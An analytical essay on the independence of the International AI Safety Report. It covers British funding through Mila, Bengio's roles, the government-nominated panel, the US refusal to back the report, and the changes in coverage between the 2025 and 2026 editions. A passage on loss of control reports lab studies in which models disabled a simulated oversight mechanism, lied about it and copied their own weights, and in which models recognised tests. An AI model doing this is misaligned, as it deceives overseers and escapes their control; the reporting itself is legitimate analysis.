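The closest thing to a replacement for clause 17 is a passage in a procurement notice. On 23 April 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced that it intended to pay Mila to help produce the 2026 edition, and in the same notice it described Bengio's job. He was to determine the Report's "final scope", choose the writers and senior advisers, manage the drafting and review the result. That is most of what clause 17 had given him, though the department did not mention final say over the wording. A description in a commercial notice would also carry less weight in a dispute than a published rule.

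The notice was mainly there to explain why the ministry was giving Mila the work without inviting other bids.

### The contracts with Mila

AISI needed an outside organisation to "source, onboard, contract, employ and pay" the people who would produce the Report. These were chiefly the technical specialists who would write it, but also graphic designers, proofreaders and a copyeditor. On 19 May 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology confirmed an award of £720,000 to Mila for work from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026.

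The ministry gave two reasons for not holding a competition. One was Mila's expertise, including what the ministry called the largest concentration of academic researchers in deep learning. This reason is fairly weak, because the contract was for finding and paying people, and nearly all of them work elsewhere. Of the 33 writers in the 2026 edition, only Shalaleh Rismani lists Mila as an affiliation.

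The better reason for choosing Mila was its connection to Bengio. The ministry considered it essential that the writers be "accountable to him as Chair", and thought that hiring them through "Yoshua's organisation" would create a direct link that no other supplier could offer. That makes sense, but it means that ministers had in effect chosen the contractor when they chose the Chair. Bengio's ties to Mila were also already loosening. According to a Mila impact report, he announced in March 2025 that he would step down as its scientific director. He stayed on as an adviser, but a month later the ministry was still calling him "Director".

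The first contract was much smaller. In August 2024 the UK government published a notice of a £200,000 award to Mila covering the interim version and the first full edition. The government held no competition for this contract either, and its only explanation was that Mila alone could provide the services "owing to technical reasons".

The second contract was worth 3.6 times as much as the first, but the two may not be comparable. The 2024 notice does not set out Mila's tasks or how long they would take, and Mila may have done more work under the second contract. It supplied more of the Secretariat's staff for the 2026 edition than for the previous one, and the team also produced two Key Updates during the second contract.

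The contract dates are a little odd because work on the Report preceded them. The government recorded the first contract as concluded on 16 August 2024, three months after the interim version came out. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, when two advisers to the Chair took up their posts, but the second contract did not start until June. Some other arrangement may have covered the gaps. If none did, people were working on the Report with only the ministry's assurance that it would fund them later.

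### How much power the money gave the host

Paying the writers through Mila protected their independence. They answered to Bengio, and no British official could discipline or sack them, whereas civil servants work for ministers and depend on their department for promotion.

The sums were also modest. Divided equally among 33 writers, £720,000 comes to about £22,000 each, before deducting what Mila paid designers and proofreaders. Most of the writers have posts at universities and research institutes, so losing the work would have inconvenienced them without causing serious hardship. It could have mattered more to anyone without such a post. The 2026 edition describes two writers as independent, including Stephen Clare, a lead writer.

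The Report's independence is weakest at the level of the Chair. The ministry was paying Chair Yoshua Bengio's own institute on a contract of less than a year, and the technology secretary was extending his appointment by 12 months at a time. The contract ran out eight weeks after the 2026 edition was published. While drafting that edition, Bengio would have known that a minister who disliked it could decline to offer another contract, without changing the text.

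There is no sign that anyone made such a threat. In spring 2025, two months after AISI dropped "safety" from its name, the ministry offered Mila more than three times as much money as before. The increase suggests that ministers were content with the 2025 edition, including its chapters on bias and copyright, or at least that they did not mind it enough to cut the budget. It is weaker evidence about the next edition, since a project with a bigger grant has more to lose.

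The contracts are evidence that the Report depends on the ministry, but not that the ministry influenced its wording. The notices are only summaries and leave out the most relevant terms, such as whether the ministry could end the contract early or withhold payment until it had approved the text. Even a term like that would show only that officials had a power, not whether they used it.

### Other funders, and the money after March 2026

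The £720,000 understates what Britain spends on the Report, because it does not include the salaries of the AISI staff in the Secretariat. The government does not seem to have published a figure for those.

No other government appears to share the cost of producing the Report. Canada pledged $1 million to AISI in 2025, but BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that the money was for the Alignment Project, an AISI scheme that funds research on making AI systems safe and reliable.

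The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists a federal contribution to Mila that runs from 2021–22 to 2026–27. Mila would therefore survive the loss of a British contract, although it might not want to pay the Report's writers from its own budget.

Other countries and organisations mostly help in kind. Governments nominate people who spend time on the drafts, and the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute did research that the 2026 edition draws on. These contributions are valuable, but they would not sustain a writing team if Britain stopped paying.

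It is unclear whether Britain has stopped paying. There seems to be no public notice of a contract with Mila for any period after 31 March 2026. In November 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology procurement record for the project still had only the two notices from that spring. The lack of a notice does not prove that payment has stopped, because the first contract became public three months after the interim version it covered. But the ministry announced the second contract within three months of publishing the 2025 edition, and by December 2026 ten months had passed since the next edition. Now that the ministry no longer exists, the Cabinet Office would presumably have to agree to a new contract.

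### Who works in the Secretariat

The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists fourteen Secretariat staff, nine at AISI and five at Mila. The 2025 edition listed eight at AISI and two at Mila. AISI's share of the staff fell from 80% to 64% during the year in which British policy moved furthest from safety. The share had already fallen by November 2025, when the Key Update listed eight people at AISI and five at Mila.

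Headcounts are a rough guide, because some of the fourteen may have worked on the Report full time and others for a few hours a week. Still, a government trying to increase its control over the Secretariat would have had little reason to let the number of Mila staff there more than double.

Only three of the eight people on AISI's team for the 2025 edition, Lambrini Das, Freya Hempleman and Hannah Merchant, are on the 2026 list, while both of Mila's stayed. The people with the longest experience of running the Report are therefore split fairly evenly between London and Montreal. Six of AISI's nine members on the 2026 list were new. They probably joined the Secretariat around the time ministers were redefining AISI's work or soon after, and may have known the new priorities better than the old ones. This is a guess, and there is no evidence that their circumstances affected how they handled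 a draft.

Little is public about what each person does. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya HEMPLEMAN* (2025) gives Hempleman's title as International Lead of the Secretariat, which suggests that AISI handled at least some dealings with other governments. Mila's *Jonathan Barry* describes Barry as director of policy in Bengio's own office and a former adviser to two Canadian prime ministers.

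At least one member of Mila's half of the Secretariat, Barry, works directly for the Chair. This makes Mila's half a stronger counterweight to the British government than the phrase "institute staff" suggests, but it does not make the Secretariat any better at restraining the Chair.

### The government's name on the Report

The Report carries other signs of British ownership besides the Crown copyright, which matters little because of the open licence. The 2025 edition is number DSIT 2025/001 in the ministry's research series, and the 2026 edition is numbered DSIT 2026/001. The ministry's address for enquiries still includes "State of Science", from the Report's old working title.

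Most of these details are routine, since a ministry normally numbers the research it pays for. But for a text like this, British law gives the Crown copyright automatically only when its own officers or servants write it as part of their duties. The Report's writers were not Crown servants, so they or Mila presumably signed the rights over to the Crown.

The Report's contact details changed slightly in the host's favour. The 2025 edition directed questions about its content to the scientific lead, Sören Mindermann of Mila, as well as to the ministry. The 2026 edition has no scientific lead and gives only the ministry's address, so complaints about British influence would also go to the British government.

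By November 2025 the government had stopped presenting the Report as its own work, at least to journalists, although it went on paying for it. In May 2024 AISI had described the interim version as one of its "products", alongside Inspect, its software for testing AI models, and wrote that "we published" it. For the 2025 edition the government issued a press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, with the ministry's press office as the only contact. By that November the Office of the Chair in Montreal was issuing the announcements. The PR Newswire release for the second Key Update lists press contacts at both Mila and the ministry.

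### Bengio's other work for the British government

Bengio was advising the British government before the Report existed. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which became AISI, named him among the first members of its expert advisory board. The others included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. National security was therefore part of the institute's work from the start, when Bengio joined.

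Eight weeks later the government asked Bengio to chair the Report. In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, he said he was honoured "to have been appointed by the UK Government". The 2025 procurement notice calls this a direct ministerial appointment, which ministers can make without an open competition.

Bengio took on more British work while he was Chair. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (August 2024) announced that he would advise a research programme at ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI systems. David Dalrymple, who worked with him there, was a senior adviser on the Report's 2025 edition. BetaKit reported that Bengio also joined the advisory board of AISI's Alignment Project in 2025.

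The most awkward combination is that he sits on AISI's board while his institute has a contract to produce a report for AISI. In most organisations, an adviser to the buyer who also had close ties to the supplier would have to declare an interest. The ministry recorded in the April 2025 notice that it had prepared or revised a conflicts assessment, but did not publish the assessment there. Nothing suggests that the advisory board had any say over the contract.

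It is unclear whether Bengio is paid for chairing the Report. Mila's announcement of his appointment, the notices for the two Mila contracts and ARIA's announcement do not mention pay. The £720,000 was for the writers and production staff, though it may also have covered some of the Chair's time. Even if he is paid, he is unlikely to depend on British money, since his website lists a professorship in Montreal, a Canadian research chair and the co-presidency of LawZero.

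The host also depended on Bengio, which gave him a good deal of protection against crude pressure. The ministry had justified skipping a competition by saying that its relationship with him was "unique" and that only Mila could do the job. If he had resigned over a disputed paragraph, the ministry would have lost its Chair and its reason for using Mila, and it would have had to explain his resignation to some thirty other governments.

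It would have been less effective against a bias that neither side noticed, because Bengio and AISI had worked together from 2023 on the same kinds of danger.

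## What the government-nominated panel did and how the United States left it

Other governments were better placed to notice such a bias because their nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel read drafts before publication and did not work for AISI or Bengio.

Britain had some influence over which governments took part, because the Panel's original membership came from the guest list of a British summit. The UK government's rules of February 2024 gave a seat to every nation present at Bletchley Park and one to the United Nations. They also called for a review of the membership after each later summit, but the same 30 countries had seats in May 2024, January 2025 and July 2025. The only new member was the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

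### Who was on the Panel in July 2025

On 4 July 2025, during the planning of the 2026 edition, the UK government published an updated list of members. It has 33 places, for 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Australia and the Philippines had yet to nominate anyone, and the other 31 members held roughly these kinds of job:

| Position | Members | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and advisers in central government or international organisations | 14 | Canada, France, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Switzerland, Türkiye, the UAE, the UK, the US, the EU, the OECD, the UN |
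| Heads and senior staff of public agencies, research institutes and advisory bodies | 10 | Germany, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Spain, Ukraine |
| Academics | 5 | Brazil, Chile, China, India, South Korea |
| Company executives | 2 | Japan, Mexico |

The government's list mistakenly describes South Korea's nominee, Kyoung Mu Lee, as technical adviser to the "Honourable Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy", which is the exact title of Nigeria's nominee. Someone presumably copied the wrong line. Bengio's interim and 2025 editions both place Lee in the electrical and computer engineering department of Seoul National University, so Lee counts here as an academic.

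Some of the other classifications are debatable. Antonio Krüger and Nuria Oliver run research institutes in Germany and Spain, and counting them as academics would raise that group to seven. The nominees of Ireland, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Singapore worked for state agencies, so they are close to being officials. If they are counted as officials, 15 of the 28 people nominated by countries worked for their own governments.

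Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that they had guidance from "over 100 independent experts", a number that includes the governments' nominees. The word "independent" looks generous, because a director general in the Turkish industry ministry, for example, may well be an expert but is not independent of the Turkish government.

Independence from the British government matters more, though, for a check on Britain. An official who answers to ministers in Paris or Nairobi has no career reason to please ministers in London, and might be quicker than a professor to suspect that another government was trying to steer the text. A professor would probably know the research better and feel freer to complain in public. The Panel reasonably included both officials and professors.

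The panel would do little to counter a preference that many governments shared. If most of them wanted people to trust AI and adopt it, their nominees would have little reason to object to a text that made adoption sound safer.

Britain changed its nominee before the 2025 edition. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, held the role in May 2024. Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser at DSIT, had replaced her by January 2025 and was still the nominee that July. DSIT was therefore commenting on drafts through the Panel as well as paying for the Report and employing much of the Secretariat. The switch came before AISI changed its name, so it was not part of that change in priorities, and a scientist was a more suitable choice than a policy official would have been. But Johnson was the only Panel member who worked for the ministry that commissioned the Report.

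### From the 2025 Panel to the 2026 Panel

Of the 33 people on the Panel for the 2025 edition, 27 were still members in July. Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, the OECD and the United States had replaced their members, and the Australian and Filipino members had left. Most members had therefore commented on the 2025 edition, the last written before AISI changed its name, and would be able to read the next one. If British officials had tried to push the text in a new direction, these members could have compared the two editions.

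The interim version and the 2025 edition name the Panel's members, but the 2026 edition lists only the countries and organisations and refers readers to the Report's website for the members' names. The countries listed include Australia and the Philippines. The United States is the only one of the original 30 countries missing from the list.

The second Key Update, in November 2025, gave the Panel's membership as "30 countries", plus the UN, the EU and the OECD. The 2026 edition gives it as "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate, because 29 countries and three organisations make 32. But a hurried reader could easily miss from the new wording that a country had left, and the edition's description of the Panel does not mention any government's departure. Bengio's own website is clearer and gives the figure as 29 nations.

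### "Technical feedback only"

The 2026 edition keeps the statement, introduced in the first Key Update, that Panel members "provided technical feedback only" and endorsed no policy approach. This presumably means that nominees could point out a factual error, a missing study or an overconfident conclusion, and that serving on the Panel did not commit their governments to anything.

The Report had always disclaimed policy recommendations, so the second half of the statement mainly protects the nominees. An official whose government opposes AI regulation could comment on a chapter about risk management without appearing to support the measures it describes.

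Bengio may have added the wording to keep the United States from leaving. He did not add it to explain the American absence, because the first Key Update, in October 2025, still counted 30 countries. In September 2025 the United States had attacked international AI governance at the UN, and wording that committed nobody to anything might have made it easier for the country to stay. Nothing public confirms this, and other governments could have wanted the same reassurance.

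The description of the Panel as giving only technical feedback is hard to reconcile with the help on scope for which Bengio thanked it in 2024, or with its members' duty to promote the findings at home. In February 2026 the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report also announced that the new edition was "backed by" the Panel, though giving technical feedback does not obviously amount to backing. The Report's organisers seem to have wanted the authority of some thirty governments while assuring those governments that they had not agreed to the contents.

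### The American refusal

The United States was on the Panel from the beginning. It nominated Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce for both the interim version and the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, so Khan's name in it does not show what the next administration thought.

Donald Trump's administration initially stayed on the panel. By July 2025 the Commerce Department had a new nominee, Abby Warren, its deputy general counsel for artificial intelligence and technology. The second Key Update counts 30 countries, which suggests that the United States was still a member on 25 November, although that sentence could have been copied from October.

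On 3 February 2026, the day the new edition came out, Harry Booth reported in TIME that the United States had declined to back it (*U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report*). Bengio confirmed this, saying that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Booth wrote that the reason was unclear, and the Commerce Department did not respond to his request for comment.

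It is also unclear what signing involved. The published procedures do not include a signing step, and the 2026 edition contains neither signatures nor an American dissent. The refusal most likely consisted only of the United States choosing not to appear among the nominating countries.

American officials may have pulled out because they disliked the text. They commented on drafts, which a government that rejected the entire exercise might not have done, and withdrew only at the end. But no source identifies a chapter or sentence they objected to.

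The other explanation is that the administration was withdrawing from international commitments of all kinds. It left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, a few weeks before the Report appeared. On AI, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the United States at a Security Council debate strongly opposed "any and all" multilateral governance initiatives. The debate took place the day before the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others.

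American conduct later in 2026 fits the second explanation better. The United States attended the Global Dialogue that summer only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A White House adviser gave a speech there about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The United States had also taken part in the Report without endorsing it, commenting on drafts and then keeping its name off the result. A general policy of taking part without endorsing would explain both cases without any disagreement over the Report's contents, though such a disagreement remains possible.

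### What the refusal can show about pressure

Bengio did not say that the United States had demanded changes as a condition of its support. If it had, and he had refused, the episode would be the best available evidence that he could resist a powerful government. The United States is home to most of the leading AI developers, and Bengio plainly wanted its support. "The greater the consensus around the world, the better," he told Booth. But if the administration was routinely refusing to endorse international documents, there may have been no demand for him to resist.

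The case shows that publication did not require any single government's support. The rules had always implied this by giving the Chair the final decision, but no government had tested it until February 2026. The edition came out on schedule, before the summit in India.

American pressure may still have affected the text. Officials commented on drafts, and the writers may have accepted some of their requests, either because the comments were right or because they hoped to keep the United States involved. Readers cannot judge, because the United States withdrew its name and does not appear in the list of contributors, and nothing else in the edition indicates that its government reviewed the text.

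The episode is even weaker evidence about Britain. The Report lost a name and some prestige when the United States left, but without Britain it would have lost the contract with Mila and most of its Secretariat. A Chair could stand firm against the threat of an American withdrawal and still give way to the threat of a British one. Britain also had less reason to refuse publicly, since its officials were present throughout the drafting and could object long before anyone had to decide whether to back the final text.

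Britain's own behaviour is a little more revealing. It had sided with the United States over the Paris declaration, but a year later it backed an edition of the Report that the United States would not. Narayan, the AI minister, wrote in the foreword that he was "delighted to present this Report". Britain therefore did not give up the Report for the sake of the Americans. This is modest evidence, because disowning a document that Britain had commissioned and paid for would have been embarrassing, and a government that had already obtained the text it wanted would also have been delighted.

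### The Senior Advisers

The Panel was one of several groups that commented on the 2026 edition. Specialists read early drafts of individual sections. The writers then prepared a consolidated draft for the Panel, the Senior Advisers, companies and civil society groups. Foreign governments therefore had no formal head start over OpenAI or the Royal Society. The AISI staff in the Secretariat presumably saw much of the material earlier, because they helped run the process.

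The Report had 26 Senior Advisers for the interim version, 32 for the 2025 edition and 24 for the 2026 edition. All of the 24 except Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University had served on the 2025 edition. Those 23, like the longer-serving Panel members, knew what the Report had looked like before British priorities changed.

Few of them depend on Britain. Four of the 24 give British affiliations: Nick Jennings, Helen Margetts, John McDermid and Gopal Ramchurn. At least eight work at American institutions, and two are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. David Dalrymple, who advised on the first two versions while working for ARIA, the British research agency, is no longer on the list. The host would know that people with this much standing elsewhere could resign publicly if they saw officials rewriting a chapter.

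Nine advisers left between the two full editions, and the Report does not give reasons. Some turnover is normal in a group of this size. Two of the nine, Pascale Fung and Olubayo Adekanmbi, had taken jobs at AI companies by the time the 2025 edition came out.

Two of the advisers helped to present the Report at the India summit on 20 February 2026. Lee Tiedrich chaired the session, and Alondra Nelson, who had held senior posts in the American government, was on the panel, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). So prominent American experts were still publicly supporting the Report less than three weeks after their government had declined to. Bengio told the audience that policymakers needed "an independent scientific assessment" of AI. Adam Beaumont, the director of AISI, was on the same panel. His presence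 made sense given AISI's expertise, but it would not have helped to persuade a sceptical delegate that the Report was independent of its host.

The advisers are a weaker check on the Chair himself, because he chooses them and the rules provide no way for them to record a dissent.

### Companies and civil society

Bengio had kept companies out of the interim version, but he announced in it that he would invite evidence from them for the next one. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition. OpenAI was among the new reviewers, while Zhipu, the only Chinese developer on the 2025 list, was no longer included.

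After the American government left the panel, the largest American developers continued to comment on drafts. They had an interest in the result because the Report assesses their products and safety practices. The Report would also have been hard to write without them, because much of its evidence comes from them. For instance, the second Key Update's figure for how often attackers get past safeguards is based on success rates that developers reported themselves.

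Company review matters for independence from Britain because AISI relied on the same firms for voluntary access to their models. If a developer asked the writers to soften a criticism, ministers who wanted to stay on good terms with that developer would have benefited without intervening. There is no evidence that this happened. The writers were free to reject such comments, and the 2026 edition contains findings that developers would not welcome, such as that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

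Review by civil society groups became much more international. The organisations thanked in the interim version were all based in Britain: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI itself. The 2025 edition had 19 civil society reviewers and the 2026 edition had 30, from countries including India, Kenya, Switzerland and Türkiye. The four non-governmental groups among the original British reviewers stayed on, and the Royal Society joined them in 2025, but by 2026 these five were only a sixth of the total. The British government would probably not have wanted so many foreign organisations reading drafts if it had been trying to increase its control over the report.

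However, five of the 30, including SaferAI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, were not outsiders, because they also employed someone on the writing team. The civil society label is also loose, since it includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry.

The host's own researchers could also comment informally on the report. The 2025 edition thanks Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, among a handful of people who gave "support, comments and feedback". The 2026 edition names 71 "informal reviewers" but not their employers, so readers have to look up who worked for AISI or an AI company. One of them, James Manyika, is a senior executive at Google.

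None of the editions prints the reviewers' comments or the writers' replies, except for Ciarán Seoighe's two dissents in the interim version, and the rest do not seem to have been published elsewhere. Johnson's requests on behalf of DSIT remain private, as do the comments the United States sent before it withdrew.

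## What changed in the text between the 2025 and 2026 editions

The comments on drafts are private, but anyone can compare the published texts. The 2025 edition covers evidence published before 5 December 2024, two months before Britain renamed AISI. The two Key Updates and the 2026 edition came out after the renaming.

If British officials steered those later texts, the content should have moved in the same direction as British policy. The texts would cover bias and other social harms less, and crime and national security more. They would also be more positive about AI's contribution to growth and less critical of the voluntary commitments that Britain relied on instead of legislation. The effect on the coverage of loss of control is harder to predict. A ministry trying to attract investors might have wanted the risk played down, but AISI researches the problem and presumably wanted readers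 to take it seriously.

### Pages by topic

The contents lists give a rough measure of emphasis. This table shows the number of pages from the start of each risk section to the start of the next, with each topic's share of the total in brackets.

| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | 5 (6%) | 5 (10%) |
| Influence and manipulation | 5 (6%) | 7 (14%) |
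| Cyberattacks | 7 (8%) | 7 (14%) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 (10%) | 7 (14%) |
| Reliability | 4 (5%) | 5 (10%) |
| Bias | 8 (9%) | none |
| Loss of control | 10 (11%) | 8 (16%) |
| Labour markets | 9 (10%) | 5 (10%) |
| Global divide in AI research | 4 (5%) | none |
| Market concentration | 5 (6%) | none |
| Environment | 11 (13%) | none |
| Privacy | 5 (6%) | none |
| Copyright | 5 (6%) | none |
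| Human autonomy | none | 7 (14%) |
| Total | 87 | 51 |

Both editions class the first four topics as malicious use. These topics take up 26 pages in each edition, but their share of the total rises from 30% to 51% because the other topics get fewer pages. Malfunctions, which include reliability, bias and loss of control, fall from 22 pages to 13 and stay at about a quarter of the total. Systemic risks, which come from the wide use of AI across society, fall from 39 pages to 12.

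Crime and security became more prominent, but only because the 2026 edition cut other subjects. Although biological and chemical weapons are a British priority, the section on them lost two pages, while the section on manipulation gained two. These page counts are a rough measure because a page may hold more words in one edition than in the other.

A more suggestive change is that the 2025 section "Harm to individuals through fake content" became "AI-generated content and criminal activity", which moved the emphasis from the victims to the crimes. AISI had set up its criminal misuse team between the two editions. But the 2026 executive summary omits child sexual abuse material from its list of these crimes, although the 2025 summary had mentioned it and Kyle had named it among AISI's priorities. An official working from Kyle's list would probably have kept it.

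British agencies also supplied some of the evidence. In the first Key Update, Bengio opened the discussion of cyberattacks with a forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and cited the same source four times. One of the two figures in the 2026 section on loss of control charts AISI's tests of whether models could copy themselves to new computers. Both agencies are obvious sources on these subjects, and the writers also cited American and European ones. Still, if a host produces good research on some risks and little on others, it can influence a review of the evidence without anyone asking for a change.

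The chapter on managing risks shrank less than the chapter describing them. Risk management rose from 35% of the main text to 38%, if the discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download, counts as risk management in both editions. A government that wanted to avoid talk of regulation would have gained little from this change.

### What the writers left out

The main change is that the 2026 edition covers only emerging risks. It acknowledges in a footnote that its scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which also covered "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". Those four subjects took up 29 pages in 2025, a third of all the pages on risks. The section on the environment was the longest on any risk, one page longer than the section on loss of control.

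The 2026 edition also drops the sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research, though the footnote does not mention them. It drops a six-page section on technical methods for protecting privacy as well.

These cuts removed Bengio's explanation of how bias can enter at each stage of building a system, from collecting data to gathering feedback from users. He had cited studies in which language models responded differently to African American English and standard American English, and others that found gender bias in Hindi models. The cuts also removed his statement that growth in AI's use of energy, water and raw materials showed no clear sign of slowing, and his warning that if banks and hospitals relied on the same few AI systems, a single fault could disrupt them all at once.

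The 2026 edition dropped some material directly relevant to safety. For example, the 2025 edition explained that legal uncertainty over copyright was leading AI companies to share less about their training data, which made it harder for outsiders to study whether the models were safe.

Some mentions of the missing subjects remain. In the second Key Update, Bengio raised a privacy concern, warning that overly broad monitoring of AI could enable surveillance of legitimate research. The 2026 edition mentions that models do worse in languages that are less common in their training data, and its section on labour markets discusses inequality within and between countries. But that section also repeats the 2025 estimates that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, and omits the accompanying estimate that the share of jobs at risk was twice as large for women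 as for men.

The narrower scope fits the brief from Bletchley Park, but the writers had previously read that brief more broadly. The interim version of May 2024 covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues note that the Bletchley Declaration, the statement governments issued at the 2023 summit, singled out risks at the frontier but also recognised wider concerns such as fairness and privacy. The mandate could therefore justify either scope.

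The 2026 edition's stated reason for its new scope is that policymakers most need help "where scientific understanding is thinnest". That would favour dropping the best-understood subjects. In 2025 Bengio had listed scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable outputs and privacy violations as well-established harms. Of these, only bias and privacy lost their sections. Apart from unreliability, the harms that remained are mostly crimes, which Britain had made a priority, while ministers had told Parliament that bias was not central to AISI's work. This is one of the closest matches between the Report's text and British policy.

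An innocent explanation is that fraud and unreliability change as the frontier moves, while bias affects AI models old and new. Better image and voice generators make fraud more convincing, and unreliable systems become more dangerous when they can act without supervision. But the 2025 edition also reported that advances in capabilities were creating new privacy risks, because organisations were using AI in healthcare and to monitor staff, so it is hard to see why privacy does not count as an emerging risk if fraud does.

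The narrowing attracted little published comment, although the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report put "emerging risks" in the title of its press release. The law firm Trowers headed part of its summary "A narrower focus on emerging risks". But Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* listed the environment among the threats the new edition covers. If a specialist publication could miss the change, many policymakers probably did too, and some may have taken the silence on bias to mean that the problem had become less serious.

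### What stayed or grew

The Key Updates gave an early indication of which subjects would stay in the 2026 edition. The Report's leaders introduced the first update in a Transformer article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which gave reasoning models as an example of how fast the field was moving. These models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were a recent development with uncertain implications when the 2025 edition came out, but by October they were "background infrastructure".

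That update covered biological risk, cyberattacks, AI companions, labour markets, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It had no section on bias, privacy, copyright or the environment. This is only weak evidence that Bengio had already narrowed the scope, because he described the update as a selection of areas with significant new evidence. However, each subject he chose reappears in the 2026 edition.

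A ministry trying to build enthusiasm for AI would not have chosen all the subjects added in the 2026 edition. A new seven-page section on human autonomy covers companion apps, with which users form continuing personal relationships. Some of these apps report tens of millions of users. Bengio wrote that they might reduce loneliness and depression, but also described concerns about emotional dependence and reported cases of self-harm. The section's summary warns that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept its answers without enough scrutiny.

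Labour markets take up 10% of the risk pages in both editions. The 2026 section reports that studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and one British study found that firms with high exposure had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. The British government would surely have cut the British study first if it had been removing awkward material about jobs.

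The 2026 edition also adds an eight-page section called "Building societal resilience", about helping society absorb and recover from harm when other protections fail. It covers measures such as strengthening critical infrastructure and developing tools to detect AI-generated content.

The 2026 Report added sections on human autonomy and societal resilience and gave more space to manipulation. These changes resemble AISI's research programme, which includes work on human influence and societal resilience, more than they resemble ministers' speeches. AISI's staff in the Secretariat could have suggested the additions, or the writers could have followed the same research as AISI did. Many researchers outside the British government also study these subjects.

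A government reluctant to regulate might like the emphasis on resilience, because it puts some of the work of managing AI on society instead of on developers. It would probably be less keen on Bengio and colleagues' argument that society needs resilience because existing measures to manage risk "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents".

### How the wording on loss of control changed

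The executive summary became more direct about loss of control. In the 2025 summary, Bengio described it as a set of "hypothetical future scenarios", reported a broad consensus that current systems could not bring them about, and described how much experts disagreed about the future. The 2026 summary still rules out current systems, but it omits the word "hypothetical" and the account of the disagreement. It warns instead that AI systems are improving in relevant areas, such as operating without supervision, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The 2026 section on loss of control still calls the scenarios "hypothesised" and describes the disagreement.

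The 2026 edition also reports more experiments. The 2025 edition described "modest" advances, based partly on tests of OpenAI's o1 model. The 2026 edition cites a laboratory study in which researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights.

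The report balances this with evidence of what models could not yet do. Agents still failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio was similarly cautious in the first Key Update, where he wrote that models' behaviour in tests "potentially raises the risk" of people losing control, but stressed that most of the evidence came from laboratories.

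Some changes made the section milder. The 2025 edition divided experts into those who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who gave it a modest probability but worried about its severity. The 2026 edition has only two groups, those who find it implausible and those who find it likely enough to deserve attention, so readers can no longer tell that some experts think it likely.

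The 2026 edition also drops a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It also leaves out the earlier edition's theoretical argument that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid human control, because a person in charge could stop it from reaching that goal. By this argument, even a machine built only to fetch coffee would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Bengio had warned in 2025 that the mathematical models behind the argument relied on unrealistic assumptions, so replacing it with experiments was a reasonable scientific choice.

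Both editions state, in almost the same words, that some experts take seriously "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The 2026 edition keeps that sentence in the summary box at the start of the section, where few readers would miss it. It would have been a more obvious target for an official who wanted to calm readers.

The 2026 section also discusses regulation more openly. It raises the question of "whether there should be rules" on the access and permissions AI systems have in different settings, and describes how hard it is to decide when a model is dangerous enough to justify mandatory measures. The 2025 section ended more generally, advising policymakers to weigh the cost of preparing for the risk against the danger of being unprepared. Neither version recommends a law, but an official who wanted to steer the text toward Britain's voluntary approach would have had reason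 to object to the 2026 version.

### Voluntary safeguards

Because Britain depends on companies' goodwill, the passages about their promises are a good test of the report's independence. In the 2025 executive summary, Bengio wrote that competition could lead companies to invest less in managing risks, and that they often shared only limited information about their systems. He also mentioned methods that "companies can employ and regulators can require".

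The first Key Update was more positive about the companies. Bengio reported that some developers had "started proactively implementing stronger safeguards". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each added protections to new models because they either could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon or had seen early warning signs of this.

The second Key Update, published a month later, was much more critical. At least 12 companies had announced safety frameworks, which set out how they would test and control their most capable models. Bengio noted that many of the measures were voluntary, which could make them easier to adapt but could also be a limitation. He cited a study that found companies had "inconsistently fulfilled previous voluntary commitments". They had done best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their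 models' weights from theft.

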